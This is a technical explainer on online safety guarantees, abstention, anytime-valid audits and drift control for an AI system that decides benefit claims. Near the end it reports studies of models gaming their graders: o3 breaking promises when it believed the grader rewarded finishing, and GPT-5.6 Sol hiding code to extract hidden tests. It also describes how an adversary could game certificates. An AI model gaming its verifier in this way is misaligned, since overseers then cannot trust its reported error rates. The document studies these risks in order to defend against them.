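The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of cases to which the rules can assign every combination of answers. It is 1 for the battery rules because a single claim can get either answer, but no rule pays someone with 60 hours left and queues someone with 30. The theorem holds if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are *smoothed*, which means the adversary chooses a spread-out distribution for each case rather than the case itself. With a smoothness of 0.1, no range of values can receive more than ten times its proportionate share of claims. Once the system has narrowed $h$ down to 0.1% of the range, at most 1% of new claims can fall there.

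When each claim is described by a single number, Plaut and colleagues also have a simpler method that works even if the adversary picks each claim exactly. It divides the range into $g$ intervals, asks the mentor about the first claim in each interval, and copies that answer for later claims there. Once an interval has received $T/g$ claims, the method splits it in half. The half that contains the earlier question keeps its answer, and the method asks again only when a claim arrives in the other half. Errors can occur only in an interval that contains a point where the mentor's answer changes. If there is one such point, they prove that the total added risk is at most $2LT/g^2$.

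If the battery range is 0 to 1 and $L=1$, 20,000 intervals limit the added risk over a million claims to 0.5%, with at most 100,000 questions. These figures include all constants. But if the full range is 100 hours, each interval covers only 18 seconds of battery life.

### When one action changes every later case

The comparison so far assumes that earlier decisions don't affect later cases, so it doesn't count the harm if a refused claimant loses their home and later returns with a worse problem that the mentor would have prevented.

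*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to such environments. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A system that has tried neither needs help because it can't tell which is which and can't undo a wrong choice. Most earlier guarantees avoided this problem by assuming that the system could recover from any error or restart periodically.

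In the extended version, regret compares the system's total reward with what the mentor would have earned by acting alone from the start. A system that enters Hell therefore keeps losing reward relative to a mentor who went to Heaven. The proof's key step is that avoiding catastrophe is enough to earn high reward. If a method keeps its total added risk below $R$ for every payoff that satisfies local generalisation, its loss of reward over $T$ steps is at most $(T+1)R$. This is because a system that departs from the mentor's path loses at most one unit of reward per step, and the total chance of departing is small.

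The reward lost and the number of questions both grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With five numbers per case and a million steps, each is about 316,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The average loss per step still approaches zero, but very slowly.

### Abstaining on planted cases

Another line of work limits the number of wrong decisions rather than the chance of catastrophe. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a setting where each case is drawn independently from a fixed distribution unless an adversary decides, before the round, to insert its own. The adversary may do this as often as it likes, and the system isn't told which cases were inserted.

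Every correct answer, including those for planted cases, follows one fixed rule from a known class. Wrong predictions count as errors on all cases, but abstentions count as errors only on ordinary ones. An agency facing a fraud ring might accept this way of counting, because it wants people to look at the ring's claims anyway. But planted claims still take up reviewers' time, and the theorems don't limit how many of them the system escalates.

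The simplest method acts only when every rule that fits the past answers gives the same answer for the new case. It never makes a mistake, so it suits irreversible decisions. With the battery rules, it escalates a claim only if the battery life falls between the longest for which the mentor paid at once and the shortest for which the mentor queued the claim. Among the first $n$ ordinary claims, at most two are next to the switching point, so the chance that the newest one is undecided is at most $2/n$. Over a million claims, this adds up to at most about 28 unnecessary escalations. The method needs answers only for escalated claims, because the answers to the others are already certain.

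But it becomes useless for slightly more complex rules. Suppose the agency pays at once if battery life falls within some unknown interval, which could be extremely narrow. Until a claim falls inside the interval, any new value could qualify, so the system has to keep escalating.

Goel and colleagues therefore allow a few mistakes and make sure the system learns a lot from each one. Given the distribution of ordinary cases, the system can measure how much remains undecided. A group of $k$ cases is *shattered* if the remaining rules can assign it every combination of answers, and the measure is $\rho_k$, the probability that $k$ fresh ordinary cases are shattered. The method abstains if $\rho_k$ would stay large whichever answer was right. Otherwise, it predicts the answer that would leave $\rho_k$ larger if right, so a mistake shrinks $\rho_k$ by a constant factor.

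The original method works through one value of $k$ at a time. For a class of VC dimension $d$, it makes about $d^2\ln T$ mistakes and at most $6d$ expected abstentions on ordinary cases. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, get a better bound by combining all the values in one total,

$$\Theta=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k,$$

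where $\rho_0=1$ and the operator chooses $\beta$. Their method abstains if $\Theta$ would stay above three quarters of its current value under either answer. Each mistake therefore multiplies $\Theta$ by at most 3/4. Since $\Theta$ starts below $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

$$\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}.$$

With $\beta=T$, the method's expected number of abstentions on ordinary cases is also at most two. Over a million cases, this setting allows up to 48 mistakes for a class of VC dimension 1 and 480 for dimension 10, even against an adaptive adversary.

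With the battery rules, $\Theta$ is 1 plus a million times the share of ordinary claims that are still undecided. The system keeps guessing until that share falls below one in a million, and only then abstains. Each wrong guess at least halves the undecided share, so the system makes about 20 mistakes, each of which could cause a death if the claim is urgent.

The proof of the mistake bound doesn't assume that the distribution is correct, so if the agency has the wrong distribution, or a new law changes it, the system may escalate too many ordinary claims but can't make more mistakes than the bound allows. For the battery rules, the agency could use 10,000 trusted past claims in place of the true distribution. That would leave a gap around the switching point containing about one ordinary claim in 5,000, so the system would escalate about 200 claims unnecessarily in a million.

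### When nobody knows what an ordinary case looks like

A system with no trusted sample has to learn what is ordinary from a stream that may contain many planted cases. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, February 2026) proved that this makes the problem much harder. Even for a class of VC dimension 1, any method must make at least on the order of $\sqrt T$ errors, counting mistakes and abstentions on ordinary cases together.

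For a million cases, the adversary builds about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 cases each. The cases in each block come from a list of about 1,000 items, exactly one of which has a positive answer, and the system can't tell which until that item appears. One block, chosen at random, consists of ordinary cases, and the adversary plants all the others. If the system abstains, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the case was ordinary and the abstention was an error. If it predicts, its chance of a mistake is also on the order of one in 1,000, since the item might be the positive one. The expected total is roughly 370 errors, compared with at most 50 when the system knows the distribution.

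Also in February, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) showed that a system can still learn any class of finite VC dimension against an oblivious adversary. The method runs a separate learner for every possible guess about which past cases were ordinary, which requires an extremely large number of learners. One of the guesses is right, and the method combines the learners so that it does nearly as well as the best one. It can keep both mistakes and wrong abstentions to about $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ cases, or 32,000 in a million, ignoring other factors.

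In November, Blanchard and colleagues reduced the balanced total to order $\sqrt{dT}$, which no method can improve by more than a constant factor, without needing all those learners. The operator can trade one kind of error for the other. For a class of VC dimension 1 and a million cases, the limits are:

| Setting of $\beta$ | Mistakes, at most | Abstentions on ordinary cases, without constants |
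|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6,900 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 695 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 70 | 100,000 |

To guarantee no mistakes, the operator would need a $\beta$ so small that the bound would allow the system to escalate every case.

Against adaptive adversaries, general results exist only for classes with extra structure. For rules that draw a straight line through cases described by $p$ numbers, the bound includes the term $p^5\ln^5T$. With two numbers and a million cases, that term is 16 million. For two numbers only, Edelman and Goel improve the total to order $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 for a million cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. If claimants' advisers learn from an agency's decisions, the agency therefore has good reason to collect a trusted sample before it switches the system on.

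### Can an operator check the assumptions?

Average guarantees on arbitrary sequences need none of this structure, because a rule such as adaptive conformal inference can respond to misses by escalating. A limit on total harm has to work before the first miss, so past answers must carry over to new cases. In the earlier example, two identical files have different right answers because one claimant has an undeclared job. This violates the assumptions of both Goel and colleagues, who require one rule to determine the answer from the file, and Plaut and colleagues, who require the mentor's action on one file to be nearly as safe on the other.

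An operator can look for violations in several ways:

- It can give reviewers pairs of nearly identical files and ask whether the action chosen for one would be safe for the other.
- It can check whether any rule in the assumed class still fits every recorded answer. If none does, either the class is wrong or a reviewer made a mistake, and the system should stop acting.
- It can look for bunching. If 5% of claims fall within 0.1% of the range, the smoothness is at most 0.02.
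- It can slip in strange files and count how many the system treats as familiar.

These checks can refute an assumption, but they can't confirm it precisely enough when errors are fatal. If reviewers find no violation in 3,000 random pairs, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such pairs violate local generalisation. At that rate, a million claims could still include 1,000 violations. Random pairs also provide little evidence about how easily an adversary could find exceptions by searching for them.

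The methods are still worth learning from. The impossibility theorem shows that a system cannot learn safely from a few questions without assuming some structure, so a system that assumes none must keep escalating a substantial share of cases. Asking about unfamiliar cases also makes sense if local generalisation holds only roughly. For the methods that limit mistakes, a wrong guess about what is ordinary wastes reviewers' time rather than putting lives at risk.

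The case against relying on the guarantees is stronger for a system that reads free text or images. Plaut and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm needs to know the class of rules and to measure perfectly how far each case is from past ones, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The methods of Goel and colleagues rely on error-free answers. If a reviewer wrongly queues one claimant with 20 hours of battery left, the zero-mistake method will then queue everyone with between 20 and 48 hours. The mistake bound of Blanchard and colleagues is uninformative for a rich class of rules, because over a million cases it exceeds the number of cases once the VC dimension passes about 20,000.

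The zero-mistake method could work where a few reliably recorded numbers determine the answer and reviewers double-check every answer it learns from. A simpler option for the urgent claims, which needs none of these assumptions, is to let the system pay claims at once but never put one in the queue, so a person decides every claim the system doesn't pay. The system's own errors are then overpayments. The agency can recover these, and an average guarantee is enough for them.

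## Testing the guarantee while the system runs

A guarantee protects the agency only while its assumptions hold and the software does what the proof describes. The agency or an outside auditor therefore has to check the guarantee against real decisions, ideally after every audited claim.

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and looks once. An auditor who repeats the test after every claim will eventually raise an alarm about a system that is exactly on target. *Anytime-valid* tests limit the chance of a false alarm across all checks combined, so the auditor can look as often as they like and stop at any time.

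### A test in the form of a bet

The auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets, decision by decision, that the system's error rate is below 5%. Before each outcome is known, the auditor picks a bet λ. The outcome then multiplies the capital by

$$1-\lambda(e-\alpha),$$

where $e$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. With α = 0.05 and a bet of 0.5, each correct decision multiplies the capital by 1.025 and each error multiplies it by 0.525.

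If the chance of an error is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1, and if the chance is higher, the average is below 1. So the capital can't grow on average while the system is unsafe, however the auditor varies the bets.

*Ville's inequality* turns this into a test. If capital starts at 1, never becomes negative and can't grow on average, its chance of ever reaching $c$ is at most $1/c$. To see why, suppose the auditor stops betting once the capital reaches 20. If its chance of reaching 20 were above 5%, the average final capital would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. An auditor who certifies the system only when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever certifying it if it is unsafe.

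With a bet of 0.5, reaching a capital of 20 takes 122 correct decisions in a row, and one error cancels the gains from about 26 correct decisions. Gains and losses balance at a true error rate of 3.7%, so this bet will usually fail to certify a system that errs on 4% of its decisions, even though that system meets the guarantee. A smaller bet would certify it, but would take many more decisions. The table gives the approximate number of decisions needed to reach a capital of 20.

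| True error rate | Bet of 0.5 | Best possible bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 170 | 120 |
| 2% | 260 | 250 |
| 3% | 650 | 610 |
| 4% | Usually never | 2,700 |

To catch a breach, the auditor can also bet that the error rate is above 5%. With a bet of 0.5, each error multiplies the capital by 1.475 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.975. An alarm goes off if the capital reaches 20, which again has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the chance of an error never exceeds 5%. If the system errs on 12% of its decisions, an alarm takes about 120 decisions, and at 30% it takes about 30. The limit on false alarms holds even if an adaptive adversary picks the claims.

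This alarm's capital shrinks while the system does well, so a breach after a good year could take a long time to detect. The agency can instead start a fresh test every week and raise the alarm when capital reaches 1,040, which is 52 times 20. The chance of any false alarm during the year is still at most 5%, and a 12% error rate takes about 285 decisions to detect.

Both tests need the right answers to decided claims. If the agency audits a random 10% of these claims and bets only on the audited ones, the tests remain valid but take ten times as many decisions.

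### One test for each threshold

Conformal Selective Acting, the method of Khosravi and Huo, uses such tests to choose a threshold. A *verifier*, such as the rule-based check in the earlier hospital example, marks each answer as a pass or a fail. The method works as follows:

1. The operator fixes 15 candidate thresholds and gives each a capital of 1.
2. When a case arrives, the system produces an answer and a confidence score, based on how often five attempts at the question agree.
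3. The system acts if the score clears the most permissive certified threshold. If there is no certified threshold, it escalates.
4. The verifier checks the answer, even if the system escalated the case.
5. Each threshold that would have let the system act updates its capital. The others keep theirs.
6. A threshold becomes certified when its capital reaches a set mark.

Running fifteen tests gives fifteen chances of a false certificate, so the capital required for a certificate has to be higher than 20. Under one of the paper's two corrections, limiting the overall chance of a false certificate to 5% requires a capital of about 494. With a bet of 0.5, reaching that level takes 252 correct decisions in a row.

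Step 4 matters because evidence for a permissive threshold can come only from cases that stricter thresholds would escalate. At the agency, reviewers already supply the answers for those cases. An operator who checked only the cases the AI decided could never get the evidence needed to loosen the threshold.

If δ is the allowed chance of a false certificate, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$, after every number of decisions $N$ at once,

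$$\text{selective risk}\;\le\;\alpha+\bar\nu+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\ln N}{N}}\right),$$

where $\bar\nu$ is an allowance for drift. The second δ covers bad luck at thresholds that really are safe. The constants in the proof show how wide the margin is. With δ = 5%, a 5% target and no drift, the limit on selective risk is 24% after 100 decisions, 7.6% after 6,000 and 5.8% after 72,000, which is about a year's work at the agency.

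Khosravi and Huo also prove that the time to certify a threshold is at most of order $\ln(1/\delta)/\eta^2$, where η is the gap between the target and the true error rate, and that no test can improve on this order. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the time. The upper and lower bounds differ by a constant factor, which is large here. For a threshold with a true error rate of 3%, the lower bound is about 1,260 decisions and the upper bound is about 72,000.

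The paper's rule also makes bets that are too small for a strict target. With α at 5%, its bets never exceed about 0.055, so the first certificate takes about 2,240 correct decisions in a row instead of 252. The agency can replace the rule without losing the protection against false certificates, because Ville's inequality allows any bet that the operator places before the outcome and that can't make the capital negative.

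### How the method did in tests

Khosravi and Huo first tested the methods on 480 streams of questions from eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics, with targets from 5% to 30%. They counted violations only after the first 500 released answers. Conformal Selective Acting and conformal risk control never exceeded the target, but conformal risk control decided nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and target. A conformal method that reweights past cases exceeded the target in 142 streams. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) and four other online rules each exceeded it in 32 to 34 of the 48 combinations.

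Conformal Selective Acting made no decisions in 15 of the combinations. At the agency's 5% target, it acted on only one benchmark, school mathematics, where the model already erred on only 5% of questions. It answered 72% of those questions with a selective risk of 2.6%. Each stream repeated the same test questions 30 times in different orders, which gave the method more than 30,000 rounds of evidence on the mathematics benchmark.

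The second test used 16 combinations of question order and target, most of them designed to be difficult. In one order, for example, the easy questions came first. "Learn then Test" in the table is a method that certifies a threshold once, on a fixed batch of past cases.

| Method | Streams above target, of 160 | Combinations with no decisions, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 |
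| Conformal risk control | 36 | 9 |
| Learn then Test | 40 | 10 |
| Reweighted conformal | 99 | 0 |
| ACI | 135 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold | 136 | 0 |

The paper's method made no decisions in 9 of the 16 combinations, which partly explains why it stayed within the target. The paper describes it as the only method that stays within the target and also acts in every setting, but the second part of that claim is wrong.

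In the third test, the models kept learning, with an update after every 100 questions. Khosravi and Huo did five runs with four base models and 10,300 questions, then replayed each run 20 times in shuffled order. They report no violations in the 100 replays and acting rates above 50%. But the targets were loose, between 15% and 40%. On a Spanish health-licensing exam, the method answered no questions at targets of 20% and 25%. At 30% it answered 91% of them, but the model's error rate on all questions was 28.5%, already below the target.

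The running error rate on competition mathematics peaked at 57.7% against a target of 40%. The paper doesn't count this as a violation because it allows for the theorem's margin. But the constants in the proof give a margin of only about 8 percentage points after 500 releases, so the peak looks like a violation.

### What the certificate assumes

When a threshold's capital reaches the mark, the test has ruled out one hypothesis, that the threshold was unsafe on every case so far. To get from there to a promise about later cases, Khosravi and Huo need three assumptions:

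- **Updates come first.** The operator fixes the model, the score and the threshold for each case before seeing its outcome. The agency can ensure this by updating the model only between claims.
- **Risk is monotone.** A stricter threshold never has a higher error rate than a looser one. A fraud ring could break this by submitting claims that get the highest confidence scores.
- **Drift is bounded.** The most permissive safe threshold may fall by at most one step on the grid within an *epoch*, the period between two scheduled restarts. In the version without restarts, it may never fall.

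An adversary would attack the third assumption. In the version without restarts, certificates are permanent, so later errors reduce a threshold's capital but don't cancel its certificate. Advisers could submit easy claims until a permissive threshold was certified, then switch to hard ones, and the system would keep deciding them. The assumption can also fail without an adversary. In the live mathematics run, the most permissive safe threshold fell after three of the seven updates.

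Each restart cancels every certificate and begins the tests again. It also raises the mark a test must reach, to keep the total chance of a false certificate below δ. By the twelfth epoch, a bet of 0.5 needs 453 correct decisions in a row to reach it. The paper recommends epochs of 1,000 to 2,000 cases for moderate drift, but at a 5% target its own bets can't certify anything in so few cases. The agency's system would therefore escalate every claim after the first restart.

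The agency can avoid part of this problem by requiring a certificate before the system starts deciding claims and stopping the system when the weekly alarm goes off. The alarm doesn't require monotone risk or bounded drift. It can't prevent a burst of errors, but it limits how long a large one can go unnoticed.

### When the verifier and the truth disagree

All these tests count only the errors that someone detects, so they can pass a system whose true error rate is well above the target. ACI has the same problem when reviewers overlook errors.

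Khosravi and Huo tested the method by randomly flipping up to 20% of the verifier's verdicts, and selective risk stayed within the 30% target. But random flips are a mild test because, as with ACI, they mostly make the method more cautious. A verifier that passes wrong answers makes it less cautious, and Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect verifiers to later work.

The gap between flagged and actual errors may widen when a model trains against its verifier. In the live runs, every update trained the model on answers that had passed the verifier, so any wrong answer the verifier missed counted as a success. Suppose the verifier at first flags 4% of the agency's decisions as errors and misses another 1%. After months of such training, it flags 2% and misses 5%. The test's capital now grows faster because fewer errors are flagged, although the true error rate has risen from 5% to 7%.

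There is evidence that training can push models in this direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

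| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. When the documents contrasted users with OpenAI's leadership and involved no grader, the effect changed little during training. This makes it less likely that the late version had simply become better at absorbing documents.

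Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader, so their concern also applies to the agency's verifier. However, they studied a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and they didn't measure how often a verifier passes wrong answers. They also cite a more direct example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. During METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

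The agency should therefore have people audit a random sample of decisions, including ones the verifier passed, and keep the results out of the model's training data. The betting tests should use these results instead of the verifier's verdicts.

### From an alarm to a response

An alarm doesn't show whether the agency should recalibrate the score, retrain the model or return to an older one. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-part system that makes this choice automatically.

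The first checks for drift without needing correct answers by comparing recent inputs and the model's uncertainty with those from a reference period. Once some correct answers arrive, it also uses calibration error. From these signals it estimates the probability of four situations: no drift, a change in the inputs, a change in the correct answers for given inputs, and a change within one subgroup.

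The second part is a risk certificate. The controller draws a random sample of recent cases, gets the correct answers for them and computes an upper limit on the error rate in that period. While the limit is below the target, the controller picks measures that use few resources and suit the likely kind of drift, such as recalibration. When the limit is above the target, it hands cases to people and schedules a return to an earlier model. If it made such a return too recently, it schedules retraining instead.

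Lamaakal and colleagues tested their controller on tissue images from a series of hospitals, with a 20% risk limit. They report 46 violations for a system that only raised alarms, 7 for their controller without the certificate and none for the full version. The full version detected drift after 20 steps, compared with 22 for the alarm-only system and 19 for the controller without the certificate, so most of the improvement probably came from how it responded to drift. But the results are inconsistent with the paper's own definitions, because the full version reportedly took 62 steps to bring risk back below the limit, while a system with no violations would never have exceeded it.

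The certificate also requires too many samples when the promised error limit is low. At step 1,000, certifying a 20% limit takes about 370 sampled cases, all error-free. A 5% limit takes about 7,100, more than the agency's system decides in a month. The number is this high because the formula doesn't account for the low variance of rare errors. For the 5% limit, a betting test with a bet of 0.5 and the same chance of failure would need about 700.

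The certificate covers a recent period, so it can lag behind a sudden change. Suppose the period is 1,000 claims, the correct answer to each claim arrives 50 claims later, and the error rate jumps from 3% to 30%. The average error rate over the period passes 5% only after about 125 new claims, by which time the system could have made about 37 errors.

### Signs of a failing rule

The escalation rate is the quickest sign to check because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If the agency normally escalates 30% of its roughly 480 claims a day, chance alone will rarely produce more than 180 escalations in a day. A rise may mean that claims have become harder and the rule is working, but it can also mean that reviewers are reporting false errors or that a fraud ring is using up the permitted misses. A fall can also be a bad sign, since a new form could make the model overconfident.

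The agency can tell these apart by comparing the system's error rates on decided and escalated claims. If the two rates move towards each other, the confidence score no longer separates good answers from bad ones, and moving the threshold won't help.

A threshold stuck at its limit is usually a sign of faulty feedback. With a 5% target and immediate feedback, ACI's level can't stay below zero for more than 19 claims in a row, because 19 hits undo a miss. If it stays there longer, the software is probably counting reviewers' mistakes as misses. If a system using Conformal Selective Acting never starts to act, there may be no safe threshold, or the bets may be too small or the epochs too short. To catch out-of-date certificates, Khosravi and Huo suggest that the operator consider an early restart if the Brier score of the confidence scores stays more than 20% above its starting level.

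The weekly alarm can also detect clusters of errors when the average error rate stays on target. If all 300 errors permitted in a month fell among one week's 1,500 decisions, the error rate that week would be 20%, and the alarm would sound after about 120 audited decisions.

To catch errors that cluster in one group, the agency can run a separate alarm for each group. With 20 groups, each alarm should sound only when its capital reaches 400, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. Larger bets are useful here because the aim is to catch gross failures. With a bet of 5, an error multiplies the capital by 5.75 and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.75. If the system errs on 40% of seasonal workers' claims, as in the earlier example, the alarm sounds after roughly a dozen audited decisions from that group. The agency can then send seasonal workers' claims to reviewers while the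 system continues to decide the rest.
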